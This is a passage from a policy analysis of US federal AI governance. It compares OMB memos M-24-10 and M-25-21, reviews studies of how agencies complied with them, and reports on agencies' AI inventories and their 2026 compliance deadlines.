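Some commenters wanted OMB to ban certain uses, including predictive policing, emotion recognition, and risk prediction in law enforcement and immigration. Others proposed banning any AI that lacked scientific validity or undermined human rights. OMB refused, saying the memo already addressed these concerns while allowing AI where it was beneficial. M-24-10 lists emotion detection and crime forecasting as presumed rights-impacting uses, so agencies have to test them and stop using them if the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks.

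In principle, an emotion detector that does not work should fail its real-world test. But the agency that wants to use it also designs the test, and another office in the same agency can carry out the independent evaluation. A ban would have removed the agency's discretion, but would also have excluded any uses that later proved valid.

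## Could agencies carry the memo out, and what survived its replacement?

Most large agencies met M-24-10's first formal requirements in 2024, but few asked for much money or staff to do the work. When OMB replaced the memo in 2025, it kept the Chief AI Officers (CAIOs), the public inventories and the duty to stop using non-compliant AI. It dropped the duties to notify people and let them opt out. When the new memo's main deadline passed in April 2026, several departments, including Homeland Security and Justice, had published no evidence of meeting it.

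### Appointments and plans in 2024

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence of compliance at 266 agencies and subagencies as of 20 October 2024. The researchers searched websites for named CAIOs, scored compliance plans against 18 criteria, read budget requests for 2025 and interviewed some CAIOs anonymously. Daniel Ho, a co-author, directs Stanford RegLab, whose letterhead appeared on the 2023 comment letter.

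All 24 of the larger agencies had publicly named a CAIO, as had nine of the 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 employees. Of all 266 agencies, only 80 (30%) had done so, partly because the count included subagencies, and it was unclear whether they needed their own CAIOs. Among parent agencies, the share was 76%. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, gives an earlier count of at least 57 agencies with CAIOs by July 2024.

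Of the 80 CAIOs, 71 held another post, most often chief information officer. CSET had asked OMB to prevent such double posts at the larger agencies. Some of the CAIOs Wang and colleagues interviewed defended double posts as practical, given the short deadlines and tight budgets, and thought a small agency might not have enough work for a full-time officer. CAIOs at larger agencies saw more benefit in a dedicated post, because answering questions from Congress, auditors and the press took so much time. The interviews support CSET's proposal more than they support a ban at every agency.

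Only the Department of Justice had appointed someone from outside government, a computer science professor. One interviewee thought the CAIO Council itself knew too little about AI.

By the same date, 42 agencies had published compliance plans and 13 had declared they did not intend to use covered AI. All the larger agencies had published plans, five of them late. Including the 11 other large agencies, 86% had complied, compared with 12% of the agencies required to publish AI plans under a 2019 executive order.

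Of the 42 plans, 37 mentioned a governance body and 25 reported internal guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how their safeguards for generative AI worked. Two-thirds reported barriers to responsible use, commonly a lack of money, skilled staff or computing infrastructure. The Department of Commerce called AI governance "broadly unfunded".

The budget requests also support much of the concern that CSET and EPIC had raised about capacity. Only 20 agencies requested staff to support their CAIO, and each of them except the Department of Defense asked for between one and nine people. Defense requested $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer, while other agencies' requests for CAIO offices averaged $270,000. These figures probably understate the resources available, because some agencies may have paid for the work from general technology budgets. Wang and colleagues warned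 of "compliance theater" and could not measure whether the new posts and plans made AI safer.

### The 2024 inventories

Agencies also had to describe their AI uses in more detail. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) included questions about how agencies were managing the risks. The resulting inventories listed more than 1,700 uses, according to FAS. The Department of Homeland Security reported 158 active uses and identified 29 as high-risk. It documented how it was reducing the risks of 24 of those.

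The quality of the answers varied widely. Friedler and Selbst contrast the Department of Veterans Affairs with the Department of Justice. Veterans Affairs reported 145 uses affecting rights or safety and had approved extensions for almost all of them. Where it had no extension, its assessments were thorough. It acknowledged that clinicians might rely too much on the score from REACH VET, a model that predicts veterans' risk of suicide, and that the model's performance was getting worse. Justice reported 140 such uses and took no extensions. It listed the key risks as "None" for every implemented use it had to assess, even a gunshot detection system with well-known accuracy problems.

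The inventories were useful because outsiders could read the answers and see that the Justice Department was not more compliant than Veterans Affairs, though it might look that way from a simple count of completed forms.

### The FAS letter and the new inventory questions

FAS wanted to preserve this level of disclosure. On 6 March 2025 it wrote to OMB, which was then revising M-24-10, and to the White House science office. The letter's 16 co-signers included the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and Public Citizen (Federation of American Scientists, 2025). Clara Langevin, an AI policy specialist at FAS, mentioned information on risks, development status, oversight and data use.

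In a companion statement, FAS argued that detailed inventories made agencies more accountable, helped them track successes and risks, and showed vendors what agencies needed. FAS also stressed that the inventories began with an executive order from President Trump's first term, a sensible argument to make to an administration that had just revoked President Biden's order on AI.

In M-25-21, OMB neither granted nor refused the request. It kept the yearly inventory, which the Advancing American AI Act requires anyway, and said that detailed instructions would follow. *Trump admin issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*, an article from the federal technology news outlet FedScoop, dates those instructions to 27 June 2025. OMB had shared them within the government but not published them.

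OMB kept most of the questions. Agencies still had to report a system's stage of development, whether they built or bought it, and whether it involved personal information, according to FEDmanager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases*. FedScoop reported that they also had to answer questions about testing, independent review and fail-safes. OMB merged several questions about dates and dropped one about procurement identifiers, which can help outsiders link a system to its contract. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also has agencies report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form. FAS therefore got most of what it wanted, although nothing shows that its letter was the reason.

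The 2025 inventory listed 3,611 individual uses at 56 agencies. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase from 1,757 in 2024. But PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives a 2024 total of 2,133, which would make the increase about 69%. The lower figure probably comes from an earlier version of the 2024 inventory. Some of the growth may also reflect better reporting. FedScoop found that agencies still differed substantially in how they disclosed high-impact uses.

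### What OMB changed in M-25-21

The replacement memo, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one "high-impact" category. The main differences are these:

| Subject | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| CAIO's minimum rank at smaller agencies | GS-15 | GS-14 |
| CAIO's role at larger agencies | AI must be "a primary role" | No such requirement |
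| Governance boards | Meet at least twice a year | No minimum number of meetings |
| Minimum practices | Nine for safety-impacting or rights-impacting AI, plus six more for rights-impacting AI | Seven for all high-impact AI |
| Notice and opt-out | Required, with exceptions | Not required |
| Pilots | Encouraged as a final stage of testing | Exempt from the minimum practices, with conditions |
| Deadline to comply or stop | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

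OMB cut the CAIO's duties from 21 items to 10. CAIOs still oversee compliance with the risk rules, but a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, a federal technology news site, recasts them as "change agents and AI advocates". OMB still urges agencies to recruit and train people and requires larger agencies to plan for this in their AI strategies, but it no longer recommends naming an AI Talent Lead.

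The new definition covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects on rights or safety. This is close to the old definition of rights-impacting AI, but OMB narrowed the accompanying presumption. Under M-24-10, it applied to AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome in one of the listed areas. It now applies only where AI is a principal basis for the decision, so an agency has a stronger case for excluding a tool like the veterans' summariser. An official other than the CAIO can make that determination, although the CAIO can reverse it.

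OMB also removed some entries from the list, including election systems and many uses in education. One of those uses was the ACLU's example, software that scores students' risk of academic failure.

Agencies must still test high-impact AI, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and take feedback. An official must now also sign the impact assessment to accept the risk, which may strengthen accountability. The exemption for pilots could weaken accountability. A pilot must be "of limited scale and duration" and have the CAIO's certification, but OMB set no maximum length or number of users.

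The rules on discrimination are much weaker. M-24-10 required agencies to check whether a system's performance differed significantly across demographic groups. M-25-21 requires them, where feasible, to look for effects that may violate civil rights law. Friedler and Selbst point out that President Trump has also rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects. They consider it much more important for algorithms than intentional discrimination, so the new wording may cover few of the cases that matter most.

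The waiver rules changed very little. OMB kept both grounds for a waiver, including "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, and kept the yearly certification and public summary. Some commentary misses this. Brookings presents public disclosure of waivers as new, and in the FAS study *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) calls the "unacceptable impediment" standard more permissive than the earlier one.

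### Continuity or reversal?

Friedler and Selbst find the continuity between the memos more notable than the changes. The definition of AI, the CAIOs, the inventories and the duty to stop using non-compliant systems all survived, although the text shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700. They argue that any administration needs a document like this to turn broad principles into steps that very different agencies can follow. Friedler contributed to M-24-10, so has some stake in showing that it lasted, but readers can check the comparison against the two texts.

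Brookings also stresses continuity, and expects agencies' earlier spending on AI experts and oversight to remain useful under successive administrations.

In *Accelerating AI in the US Government*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Goodman (2025) argues that the Trump administration "all but erases" its predecessor's policy. She notes the loss of any requirement to follow the NIST risk framework and of terms such as "equity" and "bias". She is comparing OMB's two memos on buying AI, M-24-18 and M-25-22, rather than its memos on using it. Her points about NIST and the missing terms also apply to M-25-21, a memo on using AI, which does not mention the framework or use either term. But M-25-21 requires testing before deployment, so her claim that the testing requirements have gone does not apply to it.

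The two sides mostly describe different parts of the policy. The administrative structure survived, but people affected by AI lost direct protections. If an agency uses AI in denying someone's claim, that person can still appeal, but the agency no longer has to disclose that it used AI, which makes the system's mistakes harder to challenge.

### The FAS study of 2026

In her study of 11 March 2026, Langevin compared the two memos and read the compliance plans of four agencies. She found large differences in how they handled high-impact AI:

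- **Homeland Security** required a written risk assessment for each waiver and a yearly review.
- **The General Services Administration** sent waiver requests to its CAIO and a senior board, and had a safety team to review possible high-impact uses.
- **The Department of Labor** had an impact assessment form, apparently not public, but no separate process for waivers.
- **The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency**, a small justice agency, was still developing its procedures.

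The first two did not disclose whether they had granted any waivers, and the other two expected none.

Langevin accepts that agencies need to assess different risks in different ways. She objects to differences in procedure, such as how an agency approves a waiver, which she expects to depend more on an agency's resources than on its mission. Four plans are too few to establish this for the whole government, and they show only what agencies intended to do. The problem also predates M-25-21, as the 2024 inventories from Veterans Affairs and Justice show. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies.

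Langevin's evidence on staffing is more worrying. The talent surge brought in at least 200 experts, but 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025. Many of the new AI hires were still on probation and easier to dismiss, and the government cut whole digital teams, including Homeland Security's AI Corps. Langevin found it hard to tell how much AI expertise remained. She also thought newer hiring programmes relied too much on people early in their careers, some on two-year terms.

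The study has no formal list of recommendations. Langevin concludes that the compliance plans will not work without funding, staff and political support.

### Compliance in 2026

Three weeks later, agencies reached the deadline to apply the minimum practices or stop using high-impact AI. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete.

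Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI tools as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. These decisions may have been correct, since office software is seldom the principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that in August the Office of Personnel Management took a similar view of AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants. That view is harder to accept, because pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses and a score can determine which applicants a manager considers.

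The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories or answered FedScoop. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but the department had known about the deadline for a year. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. Langevin had praised the department's detailed inventories seven months earlier.

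The Small Business Administration told the public that it had no high-impact uses, but its inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency was piloting AI to detect fraud in pandemic loans and had left this out of its inventory. Managers argued that the pilot was not high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent and OMB's list includes fraud detection in government services. The agency had also not convened its AI governance board, finished its AI strategy or written a policy on generative AI. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

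Staff shortages may make the remaining safeguards harder to apply. In October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). M-25-21 still requires human oversight of high-impact AI, so the department would have to obtain a waiver or stop using any such system it could not oversee.
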